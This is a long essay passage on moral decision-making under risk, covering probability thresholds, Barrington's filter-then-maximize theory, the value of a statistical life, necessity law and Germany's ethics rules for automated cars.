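Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) argues that lexical priority can handle risk if we borrow more from decision theory. His proposal, as Smith explains it, is to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes and then rank the options lexically. If a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy is improbable enough to ignore, both options count as causing no deaths, so the ranking depends on relieving the headache, and you may go.

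Ignoring improbable outcomes is a problem because any outcome becomes improbable if we divide it finely enough. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills. One is poison and the rest are painkillers. If we ignore anything less likely than 1 in 5 million, we may give a friend with a headache a pill from the pile. If ten of the pills are poison instead, the chance of poisoning the friend is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But if we treat each poison pill as a separate outcome, each has a chance of only 1 in 10 million, so we can ignore them all. If we list each painkiller separately too, every possible outcome falls below the threshold and we have nothing left to calculate with.

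Ignoring small probabilities would still be a problem even if there were one correct way to divide up outcomes, as Barrington (2022) shows in a master's thesis, *Deontological decision theory*. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore probabilities below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, one holding 99 civilians and the other 101. Boris can't ignore his risk, because 0.4% is above the threshold. Doris faces two outcomes that really are different, each with a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and fires. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases.

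Lee-Stronach saw that every outcome might fall below the probability threshold. He suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely one, so that at least one outcome always remains. But Smith points out that dividing the outcomes more finely can still change the verdict, because it changes which of them seem improbable by comparison.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are *abnormal*, meaning they would need a special explanation, whatever their probability. If a sober driver in a car in good condition kills someone on a short trip, something must have happened to explain it, such as a blackout or a child running into the road. But if you take a pill at random from a pile that includes poison pills and get a poisonous one, no special explanation is needed. This is still true if we treat each poison pill as a separate outcome, because picking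 any particular pill needs no more explanation than picking any other. Smith proves that if we keep dividing outcomes more finely, the verdicts eventually stop changing.

An outcome can be quite likely and still abnormal, in which case the theory allows an agent to ignore it. Smith admits that this is a problem. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and adds that people may always choose to count such outcomes. The opposite case, where an outcome is very unlikely but not abnormal, seems just as awkward to me. The theory forbids giving your friend a random pill even if only one in a billion is poison, but it allows the drive, which is more likely to kill someone.

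Whether the driver could ignore the possibility that someone is behind the stall would depend on why *p* is small. Stallholders normally stand behind their stalls, so on a market day she couldn't ignore it, even with good statistical evidence that this one was probably at lunch. She could ignore it at three in the morning with the shutters down, because a person's presence there would then need a special explanation.

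Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* tries to answer three objections from Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson. One is that if two options differ only in a possibility the agent ignores, she may pick the one that would be worse if that possibility came about. Smith replies that she could use ordinary expected value to break the tie. Another is that people could ignore illnesses that doctors can easily treat, such as early Lyme disease. Smith thinks someone with no symptoms and no tick bite may ignore Lyme disease when she books a trip, but not if she has been bitten.

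Their last objection is that some dangers are too severe to ignore, such as high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith answers that knowing the average level is low doesn't make a high level abnormal, but a clean test result would. He accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore even a possible catastrophe, and he thinks it should. For example, a trip to the shops could conceivably kill a diplomat and start a nuclear war, but few of us would choose a supermarket with that possibility in mind.

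### Putting a ceiling on benefits

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, by Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), defends absolutism using orthodox expected value, without infinite values. It sets an upper limit on the combined value of all lesser benefits, an approach Black (2020) also developed. Each additional benefit adds value, but less than the one before, so the total never reaches the limit. If the disvalue of violating the constraint is greater than this limit, no quantity of lesser benefits can justify an action that is certain to violate it.

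The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then forbidden no matter how many people it would save, but an act with just under a 10% (100/1,000) risk of killing one is allowed if enough lives are at stake. The risk threshold follows from the two values, so it doesn't have to be a separate rule. A stricter constraint is represented by a more negative value for killing, which lowers the threshold.

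The ceiling causes trouble when benefits are already close to it. In an example that Barrington adapts from other philosophers, Gary runs a charity, and if he gets to work today he will approve a plan that saves 5 million lives. He can take either of two cars, one of which costs $1 more to drive but cleans the air, saving one extra life. Suppose a dollar is worth 1, the first life saved is worth 1 million, and the ceiling on saving lives is 5 million. The other 4,999,999 lives in the plan are then worth less than 4 million in total, or about 0.8 each on average. The extra life is worth even less, so on this view Gary should keep the dollar.

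We could avoid this by counting only the lives that one option saves and the other doesn't. Both save the 5 million, so we would be comparing one life with one dollar. But then the value of saving a life would depend on which other options were available, which is strange.

### Filter first, then maximize

Barrington thinks these theories fail because they ask a single calculation to do two jobs. His alternative, *Filtered Maximization*, separates them, and it is the most explicit version of screening followed by ranking in this debate. It works like this:

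1. Give every possible outcome a *duty value*, which measures how far the agent violates her duties in it. Barrington uses −10 million for killing one person and −20 million for killing two.
2. Work out each option's expected duty value, in the same way as an ordinary expected value.
3. Remove every option whose expected duty value is below a fixed limit, such as −1,000.
4. Among the options that remain, choose the one with the highest expected value, counting everything, including any deaths that might still occur.

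For an option that might kill one person, step 3 amounts to a risk threshold. It removes the option if

*p* × (−10,000,000) < −1,000, that is, if *p* > 1/10,000

If the option might kill two people at once, the cut-off is 1 in 20,000. The thesis gives 1 in 5,000, which must be a slip, since it would allow a higher risk of killing two people than of killing one. If breaking a promise is worth −10,000, the agent may run a risk of up to 10% of breaking one. The limit is the same for every duty, and more serious violations reach it at a lower probability.

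Barrington tests his theory and its rivals on a series of choices that Gary faces when he wants to get to work.

| Car | How it differs | What Gary should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Car | Has a high chance of killing someone | Stay at home, however useful the trip |
| Safe Car | Has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing someone | Drive it, if the trip is worth making |
| Nuclear Car | Is as unlikely to crash as Safe Car, but a crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons | Prefer Safe Car |
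| Autonomous Car | Is like Safe Car, but with almost no chance of killing anyone | Prefer it to Safe Car |
| Carbon Car | Saves one more life than Safe Car and costs $1 more | Prefer it to Safe Car |

Assigning infinite disvalue to severe harm gives the right answer only in Unsafe Car. Lexical priority that ignores small probabilities does better, but it can't distinguish Autonomous Car from Safe Car, because Gary ignores the chance of a death in both. A ceiling on benefits gives the right answers in the cases before Carbon Car but fails in Carbon Car.

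The filter rules out Unsafe Car at step 3. Safe Car has an expected duty value of −10 and remains. Nuclear Car could kill 8 billion people, and even at a one-in-a-million chance its expected duty value is −80 billion, so the filter rules it out too. Autonomous Car also remains, and step 4 favours it over Safe Car because Gary still counts the small risk of a death.

For Carbon Car, Barrington needs more than one filter. He puts the duty not to kill on the top tier, the duty to save lives below it, and everything else at the bottom. Gary filters for the top tier alone, then for the top two together, and then maximizes. Because the higher duty counts again in each later round, a lower duty can't override it. Carbon Car comes out ahead wherever the limit for saving lives is, because it saves one more life.

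These are good tests, and the theory passes them. But Barrington chose them himself, and they all concern one person making one trip.

### What filtering costs

Barrington names three principles of decision theory that his theory violates.

*Independence* implies that when two options have the same result in some state of the world, that state shouldn't affect the choice between them. Suppose a killing is worth −100 and the limit is −5, so the filter removes any option with more than a 5% chance of killing someone.

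| Option | State 1 (94%) | State 2 (4%) | State 3 (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good result | Bad result | Agent kills someone |
| B | Good result | Agent kills someone | Agent kills someone |

B has a 6% chance of killing someone, so the filter rules it out and the agent chooses A. But the options are identical in state 3. If she learns that state 3 hasn't happened, B's risk falls to about 4.1% and the filter no longer rules it out. She may then prefer B, if the bad result is bad enough. Barrington isn't worried by this, and he seems right, because an absolutist cares whether the total risk is too large, and that total includes the risk in state 3.

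According to *dominance*, you should prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some. In Barrington's example, you are pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills her but saves a great many other people. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger just frightens her. You would have to refrain if you knew that chamber 1 was loaded, because you may not kill to save others, and you would also refrain if you knew it wasn't, because there would be no reason to scare her. But you don't know, and if a 1% risk of killing her is within the limit, you should pull the trigger for the chance to save the others, which conflicts with dominance. An all-knowing adviser would tell you not to, and you could predict that advice before asking. Barrington sees reasonable arguments on both sides.

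Barrington finds the last violation hardest to justify. If 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, pulling the trigger is almost certain to kill Amber, so the filter excludes it. But suppose you decide to toss fourteen coins and pull the trigger only if they all come up heads. The chance of killing her is then 0.99 × 0.5¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,500, which is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the filter allows the plan. Under this view, if enough lives depend on it, you should toss the coins and then shoot her if you get fourteen heads. This is deeply at odds with absolutism, but Barrington doubts that any absolutist who allows small risks can avoid it.

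The theory also gives no guidance when it rules out every option, a problem Barrington lists as unresolved. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed on a crowded street may have only options that risk severe harm.

The example of the two skiers is also a problem for the filter. One trip in Safe Car has an expected duty value of −10, so the filter allows Gary to drive to work every day if he decides on each trip separately. But committing in advance to 101 trips has an expected duty value of −1,010, so the filter rules that out.

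This is probably unavoidable for any fixed limit. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach says that a theory of risky acts should give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that aren't certain to break a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. He proves that no theory can meet all these conditions if it forbids acts based only on their possible outcomes and how probable those are, regardless of the alternatives. Such a theory has to set a fixed limit on probability, expected value, or some other measure of risk, and enough permitted acts will add up to a forbidden one. His proof seems to apply to Barrington's view, although it isn't aimed at it.

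An absolutist could reply, as Lee-Stronach mentions, that there is a correct level at which to describe actions, or that a series of acts is never morally equivalent to a single act. He also argues that other forms of absolutism, which don't rely on a fixed limit of this kind, can meet the conditions.

Huemer recommends replacing absolute constraints with heavy but finite weights. If a certain killing has weight *W*, a probability *p* of killing can be given weight *p* × *W*, and no threshold is needed. The marksman's two shots together then have twice the weight of one and save twice as many people, so if either is worth taking, both are. As far as Huemer can see, any evidence for an absolute constraint would support this moderate view equally well.

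### The van case at three probabilities

The rival methods agree about many risks, so it helps to see where they part. To run the numbers we need a price for a death, and $10 million will do for illustration, leaving aside where such figures come from. It also makes Barrington's −10 million and the dollar losses use the same units. Since the parked car is empty,

EV(Left) = −$40,000

EV(Right) = −$2,000 − *p* × $10,000,000

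| *p* | EV(Right) | Expected value | Filter, then maximize | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −$102,000 | Left | Left | Left |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$12,000 | Right | Left | Left |
| 1 in 100,000 | −$2,100 | Right | Right | Left |

When the risk is 1 in 100, the driver turns Left under all three methods. At 1 in 1,000, she turns Right if she goes by expected value, because the expected cost of the risk is only $10,000 and she saves $38,000 of property. If she uses the filter, she turns Left, because Right has an expected duty value of −10,000 and is ruled out. At 1 in 100,000, Right's expected duty value is only −100, so the filter allows it, and she turns Right because its expected value is much higher. Only a driver who gives lives lexical priority still turns Left and wrecks the car.

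We can also express these verdicts as the amount each driver pays to avoid a death. Turning Left always costs $38,000 more than Right. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, that is $38 million for each death avoided on average, and when *p* is 1 in 100,000 it is $3.8 billion. Lexical priority sets no upper limit on this amount. The filter does, but oddly, only when *p* is below 1 in 10,000. Just above that probability, the driver pays about $380 million per death avoided, and would pay any amount if the car were worth more, but just below it she won't pay more than $10 million.

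That jump matters because nobody can estimate *p* so precisely, especially in a second. The ranking by expected value also changes at a threshold, *p* = 0.0038 (about 1 in 263), but the two options are almost equally good there, so a driver who slightly misjudges the probability loses very little. At the filter's limit, a slight misjudgment can lead her to choose an option she must not consider instead of the one she ought to choose.

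Suppose the delivery company that owns the van uses the filter and expects eleven brake failures like this one over the years, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance that someone is behind the stall. Any single driver should turn Right. But an instruction telling all eleven drivers to turn Right has an expected duty value of −1,100, which is below the limit, so the company would have to tell them to turn Left.

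## Weighing injury to people against damage to property

A driver who chooses by expected value and a driver who gives lives lexical priority over property both think a death is far worse than a wrecked car. They disagree about whether damage to property can ever outweigh a small risk to a person, and the answer depends partly on why people matter more than property.

### Why people come before things

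Owners can usually replace lost property or accept money for it, but nobody can replace a dead person or compensate her for her death. Property also matters mainly because of how it affects people, whereas a person's life matters to her even if she is of no use to anyone else.

Some property can't be replaced, though. In a museum fire, a rescuer might be able to save either a guard or the only manuscript of a great poem. Money couldn't bring the poem back, but almost everyone thinks she should save the guard, so replaceability can't be the whole explanation. The other reason explains this case better, because no reader would lose nearly as much as the guard would. Someone who thinks great works are valuable apart from anyone's enjoyment of them can't rely on that reason, and has to say simply that a life is worth more.

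Irreplaceable things seem to justify some risk to people. When Notre-Dame burned in April 2019, firefighters climbed into its north tower to stop the fire from bringing it down, although there was nobody to rescue there. Hardly anyone would have sent them into a burning warehouse to save office furniture. It also matters that the firefighters had chosen a dangerous job, since nobody would have thought it right to force a passer-by to take the same risk.

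Suppose a driver must break a stranger's wrist to avoid wrecking a poor family's only home. The home could be rebuilt, perhaps for less than the price of a luxury car, but if the family has no insurance or savings, nobody will pay for it. Wrecking it would harm people too, by making the family homeless, so "people before property" doesn't settle what the driver should do, though it seems to favour sparing the stranger.

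Livestock are the clearest exception to the idea that property matters only through its owners. If a barn fire kills forty cows, insurance money can help the farmer replace them, but it can't compensate the cows that died. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which advised the German government on self-driving cars, ranked preventing injury to people first, protecting highly developed animals second and preventing simple property damage last.

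The reasons for putting people first are also weaker when the injury is slight. A bruise heals, and most people would accept a modest sum as compensation for one. It would be absurd to let a cathedral burn down to save somebody from a bruise, so people can plausibly take priority over property only when the injury is severe, judged by the size, duration and permanence of the loss.

### Priority or exchange

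On one view, safety from severe injury has lexical priority over property, so damage to property matters only when the options are equally safe in that respect. Nozick's point that persons are separate supports this view. Turning Right leaves the car's owner $40,000 better off but endangers whoever is behind the stall, and the owner's gain can't make up for that person's death.

On the other view, injury and property damage can be traded off. A severe injury has a very large but finite weight, so enough property damage can outweigh a small enough risk of one. People already seem to accept this when they plan roads and buildings. A city could put crash barriers along every street, and builders could give every house a second staircase. Both would save some lives, but the money usually goes to other things.

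The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists one value for deaths and another for travel time, and the department's analysts use both when they assess new rules. If an hour of travel is valued at $20 (an invented figure) and a death at $14.2 million, a rule that prevents one death would do more harm than good if it added more than 710,000 hours to travel time, or about one minute to each of 43 million trips.

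A believer in lexical priority can answer that budgets show what governments do, not what they ought to do. That is true, but a government that followed her view could not spend anything on parks or orchestras until no further spending on safety could reduce anyone's risk of severe injury. She could limit the priority to harm that an agent *does*, so that it wouldn't cover a city that fails to prevent deaths because it has no barriers. But driving to a concert also puts pedestrians at risk, and few people think it's wrong.

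Another problem is that money can buy safety. When *p* is 1 in 100,000, turning Left prevents 0.00001 deaths on average and costs an extra $38,000. Spending that money on barriers that prevent one death per $14.2 million would prevent about 0.0027 deaths, more than 260 times as many. A city that owned both the car and the stall would therefore save more lives by wrecking the stall and spending the $38,000 difference on barriers. This argument applies to governments and companies that have safety budgets, but it is of little use to the driver, because the car's owner would not have spent the $38,000 on barriers.

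### How economists value a small risk

Economists who value lives don't ask what someone would accept in return for being killed. They look at what people will pay to make a small risk slightly smaller. The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, explains the method with 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for such a reduction. If it lowers each person's chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, it prevents one death among them on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it. This is the *value of a statistical life*:

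average payment ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which of the 100,000 would have died. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* uses the same example with a payment of $50 each, which gives $5 million. The result depends on how much people are willing to pay.

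Economists can estimate this from surveys or from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that each year the second kills one more worker in every 10,000 and pays $1,000 more. Workers who take the second job seem to accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which again gives $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers adjust for factors such as education, industry and region.

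The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, page updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value was $9.1 million in 2012, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes go up.

In the van case, Left and Right tie when

$40,000 = $2,000 + *p* × *V*, so *p* = $38,000 ÷ *V*

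where *V* is the value of a death.

| Value of a death | Probability at which Left and Right tie |
|---|---|
| $9.1 million (official figure for 2012) | 0.42%, or 1 in 239 |
| $10 million (used in the earlier comparison) | 0.38%, or 1 in 263 |
| $14.2 million (official figure for 2025) | 0.27%, or 1 in 374 |

At a risk of 1 in 300, a driver who used $10 million would turn Right and one who used $14.2 million would turn Left. At 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the driver would turn the same way with either figure.

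### Objections to the figure

The most familiar objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. If people in a rich district would pay $100 each for a small reduction in risk and people in a poor district only $50, their lives would be valued at $10 million and $5 million. A government that used these figures would clean up the air in the rich district first. EPA (2024) holds that the value should ideally reflect the preferences of the people a policy affects. Its stated reason for relying on existing general estimates instead is practical rather than moral, since analysts rarely have the time or money to find out these preferences. In practice, American agencies generally apply one figure to rich and poor alike, which avoids the worst of this problem.

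A single figure can also be unfair to poor people who have to pay for their own safety. If a poor town has to fund its own flood wall, a rule that makes it spend up to $14.2 million for each death prevented may take money that residents would rather spend on rent and food. This objection doesn't apply when someone else pays, such as a factory owner who has to clean up the factory's pollution.

Agencies have also disagreed about whether the value should depend on age. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the value for children, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) restored a single value for all ages. It cited the economist Kip Viscusi, who had written that there was no sound rationale for the doubling. Children have little money of their own, so an estimate for them must rest mostly on what their parents would pay.

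The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, objects that the wage studies mostly cover blue-collar jobs held by men. The studies also assume that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. If a man works in a mine because nobody else in town is hiring, his wage doesn't show what his life is worth. Defenders reply that every budget implies some value for a life, and that agencies save fewer lives than they could if they don't choose one openly. If a department spends $5 million to prevent one death at one junction and refuses to spend $2 million to prevent one at another, it could save more people with the same money. This is a good reason to use a consistent figure, but it doesn't show that the figure should come from wages.

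People also care more about known victims than about statistical ones. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public will send money for a sick child's operation but won't mourn the deaths that follow when a hospital loses its tax funding. According to the EPA, the value of a statistical life isn't an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The EPA Science Advisory Board (2022) thought the name misled people about this and suggested "value of risk reduction" instead.

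John Broome raised an objection in 1978 that a new name doesn't answer. If someone dies because a city left out a safety measure, he presumably would not have accepted any sum of money for his death. Broome asked why the cost of that death should become finite just because we don't know who he is. The usual reply is that each of the 100,000 people can reasonably prefer $100 to a tiny reduction in risk. If all of them would have preferred the money, the one who dies has lost a gamble that was worth taking.

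This reply works best when the people who run the risk also get the money. In the van case, the person behind the stall runs the whole risk while the car's owner benefits. The driver could say that everyone is sometimes near a runaway van and sometimes owns a parked car, so a rule that allows small risks saves everyone money in the long run. This argument is less convincing to a stallholder who can't afford a car.

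The difference between known and statistical victims also affects Straight. Suppose the parked car were a vintage Ferrari worth $50 million, as a few have been. A driver who ranked options by expected value and valued every death at $14.2 million would have to run over the pedestrian to save the car. Economists don't have to accept this conclusion, because the official figure was never meant for the certain death of a particular person. But then the driver needs a much higher figure for such deaths, or a constraint against causing them.

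### Money against electric shocks

Wage studies estimate how much money people will accept to take a risk themselves. *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much people will accept to cause pain to somebody else. The study put 160 adults into 80 anonymous pairs, each with a decider and a receiver, and adjusted the intensity to each person's pain threshold so that the electric shocks were painful but tolerable.

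The decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The money would always go to the decider, but the shocks would go to the decider in half of the choices and to the receiver in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. They kept the decisions secret so that deciders wouldn't have to worry about their reputations. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the average prices per shock.

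| | Shock to oneself | Shock to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money wanted for adding a shock | 30p | 50p |

Deciders would give up £8 to spare a stranger 20 shocks but only £4 to spare themselves the same number. They also took longer to decide when the shocks were for the stranger. They weren't especially generous otherwise, giving on average only 20% of their winnings to charity.

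The researchers modelled the choices with a simple formula, which Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, explain:

*V* = (1 − κ) × Δ*m* − κ × Δ*s*

Here *V* is the value of choosing the more harmful option, Δ*m* is the extra money it brings, and Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks. κ measures how much the person cares about shocks compared with money, and it can differ for shocks to oneself and shocks to others. If κ is 1, money has no effect on *V* and the person won't add a shock however much they are offered, so avoiding shocks has lexical priority over money. With money in pounds, someone who wants 50p for each extra shock has a κ of one third. The average participant was willing to trade, but the pain was mild and theRewards were at most £20 a choice, so we can't infer that the same people would accept money for a serious injury such as a broken leg.

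The stakes were real, and people who only imagine such choices may overestimate their scruples. *What we say and what we do* describes an earlier experiment in which people traded pain for money and kept more when the money was real than when it was imagined. Still, the difference between self and stranger also appears in imagined choices. In an online version reported in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks and in 37% when they would get the shocks themselves.

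*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017), an independent study of 63 people, replicated the original finding and added a new condition. Participants again turned down more offers when they would get the money and somebody else the shocks than when they would get both. They turned down even more when they would get the shocks and somebody else the money. People who gave up a lot of money to spare a stranger pain were no more willing than others to suffer for a stranger's benefit. Similarly, a driver might give up her savings to avoid hitting a pedestrian but not injure herself by steering into a wall.

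The effect also depends on whether people stand to gain or lose money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, tested 80 people and found the effect when the more painful option brought a larger gain, but not when it meant a smaller loss. The result is therefore harder to apply to property damage, since the van driver is trying to limit a loss. In a second study, a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, restored the effect when people stood to lose money.

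People may care more about a stranger's pain than their own, or they may put less value on money they get by hurting someone. Yu and colleagues favour the second explanation because of a brain-imaging study. In participants who favoured the stranger most, a region that responds to rewards reacted less to money earned from the stranger's shocks than to money earned from their own. An experiment without money also supports this explanation. In *Social discounting of pain*, people chose between pain for themselves and pain for somebody they knew. They tended to protect the person closest to them at their own expense, but by the 45th closest they put themselves first. However, participants in the study by Volz and colleagues turned down about as many offers when the person getting the shocks also got the money. If reluctance to profit from someone else's pain were the whole explanation, they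 should have turned down fewer of those offers.

### Necessity and the choice of evils

The law lets people damage property to prevent serious injury, but it doesn't assign a fixed value to either. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, calls this defence *choice of evils*. It justifies an otherwise criminal act if the person believes the act is necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law against it is meant to prevent. Climbers who break into a house to shelter from a storm fit this description, as does a driver who wrecks a parked car to save a pedestrian. But if the driver had known for weeks that her brakes were failing, she could lose the defence for any offence that requires only recklessness.

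The defence is weaker when someone injures a person to protect property. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple had rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a man who broke in to steal old jars. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld an award of damages to the thief, because owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property.

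Courts and lawmakers agree much less about killing one person to save others. An English court rejected necessity as a defence to murder in 1884, after two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. But the commentary on the Model Penal Code allows that saving more lives could justify a killing.

A person may have to pay for damage even when she was right to cause it. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) decided the leading American case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie*. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew had finished, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would come. They kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing lines as they chafed or broke. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

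The court found that the crew had acted prudently and that leaving would have been reckless. It still made the shipowner pay for the damage, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the *Reynolds* and thrown it against the dock, or if the lines had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had hit another boat. The judges compared the crew to people who take a valuable cable from the dock to secure their ship, and who would undeniably have to pay for it however badly they needed it.

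Justice Lewis dissented. The majority had conceded that the shipowner would owe nothing if the crew had used the stronger cables from the start, and he asked why changing the lines during the storm should make a difference. He thought anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. This is a good objection to the majority's distinction between damage caused by the crew and damage caused by the weather, but it's less effective against the underlying idea that someone who saves her own property by using yours should bear the cost.

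The court also discussed *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case about a boat that sheltered from a storm at a private dock on Lake Champlain without permission. The dock owner's employee untied the boat, and the storm drove it ashore. The dock owner had to pay for the resulting injuries. The Minnesota judges thought that if the dock owner had let the boat stay and it had damaged his dock, the boat's owner would have had to pay him. So in an emergency, property owners have to let other people use their property, but those people must pay for any damage they cause.

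In the van case, this suggests that the driver may turn Left but that somebody owes the car's owner $40,000. The court's reasoning doesn't quite settle who, because in *Vincent* the shipowner both caused the damage and benefited from it, whereas here the driver causes the damage and the pedestrian benefits. It would be strange to charge the pedestrian, who was only crossing the street. The van created the danger, so its owner or insurer should probably pay.

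### Why permitted damage can still call for compensation

Feinberg gave the best-known philosophical example in 1978. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin that is clearly private property. He smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. He is surely justified, but he should pay for what he used.

Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right, which Johnson applied to killing one person to prevent a catastrophe, fits this case well. The hiker *infringes* the owner's property right but doesn't *violate* it, because he does nothing wrong. The right still has force even though the hiker's need outweighs it, which is why he owes the owner money and an explanation. Thomson thought that if the owner had no right against the break-in, it would be hard to say why the hiker owed him anything.

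Other philosophers think the right itself has an exception for emergencies, so the hiker doesn't infringe it. They can explain the payment by saying that he benefited at the owner's expense, and that the person in an emergency should bear its cost. *Vincent* fits either explanation, since the court never accused the crew of wronging the dock's owners. The van case is harder to explain by benefit, because the driver doesn't gain $40,000 by turning Left. Thomson could say that the driver infringed the owner's right, but the case doesn't refute her critics, who could say that whoever puts a dangerous van on the road should pay for what it destroys.

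The hiker may break in even if he has no money. The Minnesota court noted that theologians think a starving man may take what he needs to stay alive, and it thought he would have to pay only once he was able to. This is a problem for Nozick's assumption that we may infringe people's rights if we compensate them fully. If the permission depended on payment, a hiker who would never have money would have to freeze outside. It's more plausible that he may break in because he needs to, and that he then owes the owner compensation for infringing his right.

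### Germany's rule for automated cars

People who program driverless cars have to weigh injury against damage before an accident happens, while courts usually do so afterwards. Rule 7 of the report by Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gives priority to protecting human life when an accident is unavoidable. It requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Engadget's *Germany will implement ethical guidelines for self-driving tech* (2017) reported that the transport ministry would implement the guidelines of the commission, which consisted of 14 scientists and legal experts. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles also gives human life the highest priority when a car can't avoid causing some damage.

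This sounds like lexical priority, and elsewhere in its report the commission calls the priority of life unconditional. But the commission also doubted its own rule, because damage to property, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could injure many people. It admitted that a car can't reliably minimise injuries unless it also estimates those that would follow from damaged property. The hospital generator is a smaller example of the same problem.

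The commission kept the rule because cars couldn't yet make such estimates, and a simple rule that works in most accidents is better than a perfect one that no car can follow. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as a method of deciding, but it isn't evidence that injury to a person is always worse than damage to property. The tanker case suggests that the commission didn't believe this without qualification.

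Rule 7 also doesn't specify how likely an injury has to be. Read literally, it would require an automated van to turn Left even if the chance of someone being behind the stall were 1 in 10 million. The commission was much less strict about whether to allow automated cars on the road. It counted greater mobility among the cars' purposes and accepted that some people would die in accidents, as long as the cars did less harm than human drivers. It also wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom.

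The commission could defend the difference by pointing out that everyone shares the general risks of traffic and most people benefit from traffic, while a person in the path of a particular car is in immediate danger and gets nothing in return. It used similar reasoning when it compared programs that reduce the total number of victims to compulsory vaccination. Such a program may be justifiable if it lowers everyone's risk equally before anyone knows who will be hurt.

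This reply is good when the danger ahead is substantial but less convincing when it is tiny. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so a ten-mile trip carries a risk of death of about 1 in 10 million. It would be odd to let a car drive ten miles to fetch a pizza and then make it wreck a $40,000 car to avoid a risk of the same size.

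## Whether many small losses outweigh one grave loss

In the van case, the driver weighs a risk to one person against damage to one owner's car. Property damage can also be spread across a great many owners, each of whom loses little. Suppose a rescue crew has time to do only one of two jobs. It can free a worker trapped under a collapsed wall, who will otherwise die, or it can vent a gas tank that will otherwise explode, hurting no one but breaking one window in each of *N* houses. Each window costs $200 to replace.

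Someone who adds up the losses will say that the crew should save the windows if *N* is large enough. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, and at that figure *N* has to exceed 71,000. Using a higher figure for a known victim only raises this threshold, to 7.1 million if the figure is a hundred times as high. Others think no number of windows is enough, because the worker stands to lose his life and no householder stands to lose more than $200.

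They disagree about *aggregation*, which means adding up gains and losses across different people. Constraints on killing don't settle this disagreement, since the crew kills nobody whichever job it does.

### The transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known case against adding up small losses to outweigh a grave one. In Politika's retelling, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. He is getting very painful electric shocks, and sparing him requires interrupting the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which would spoil the match for millions of viewers. Most people think we should help Jones, however many are watching.

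If we add up the losses, whether to stop the broadcast depends on how many people are watching. Suppose the shocks are as bad for Jones as missing fifteen minutes is for a million viewers put together. We should then stop the broadcast if 900,000 people are watching, but leave him there until the match ends if 1.1 million are.

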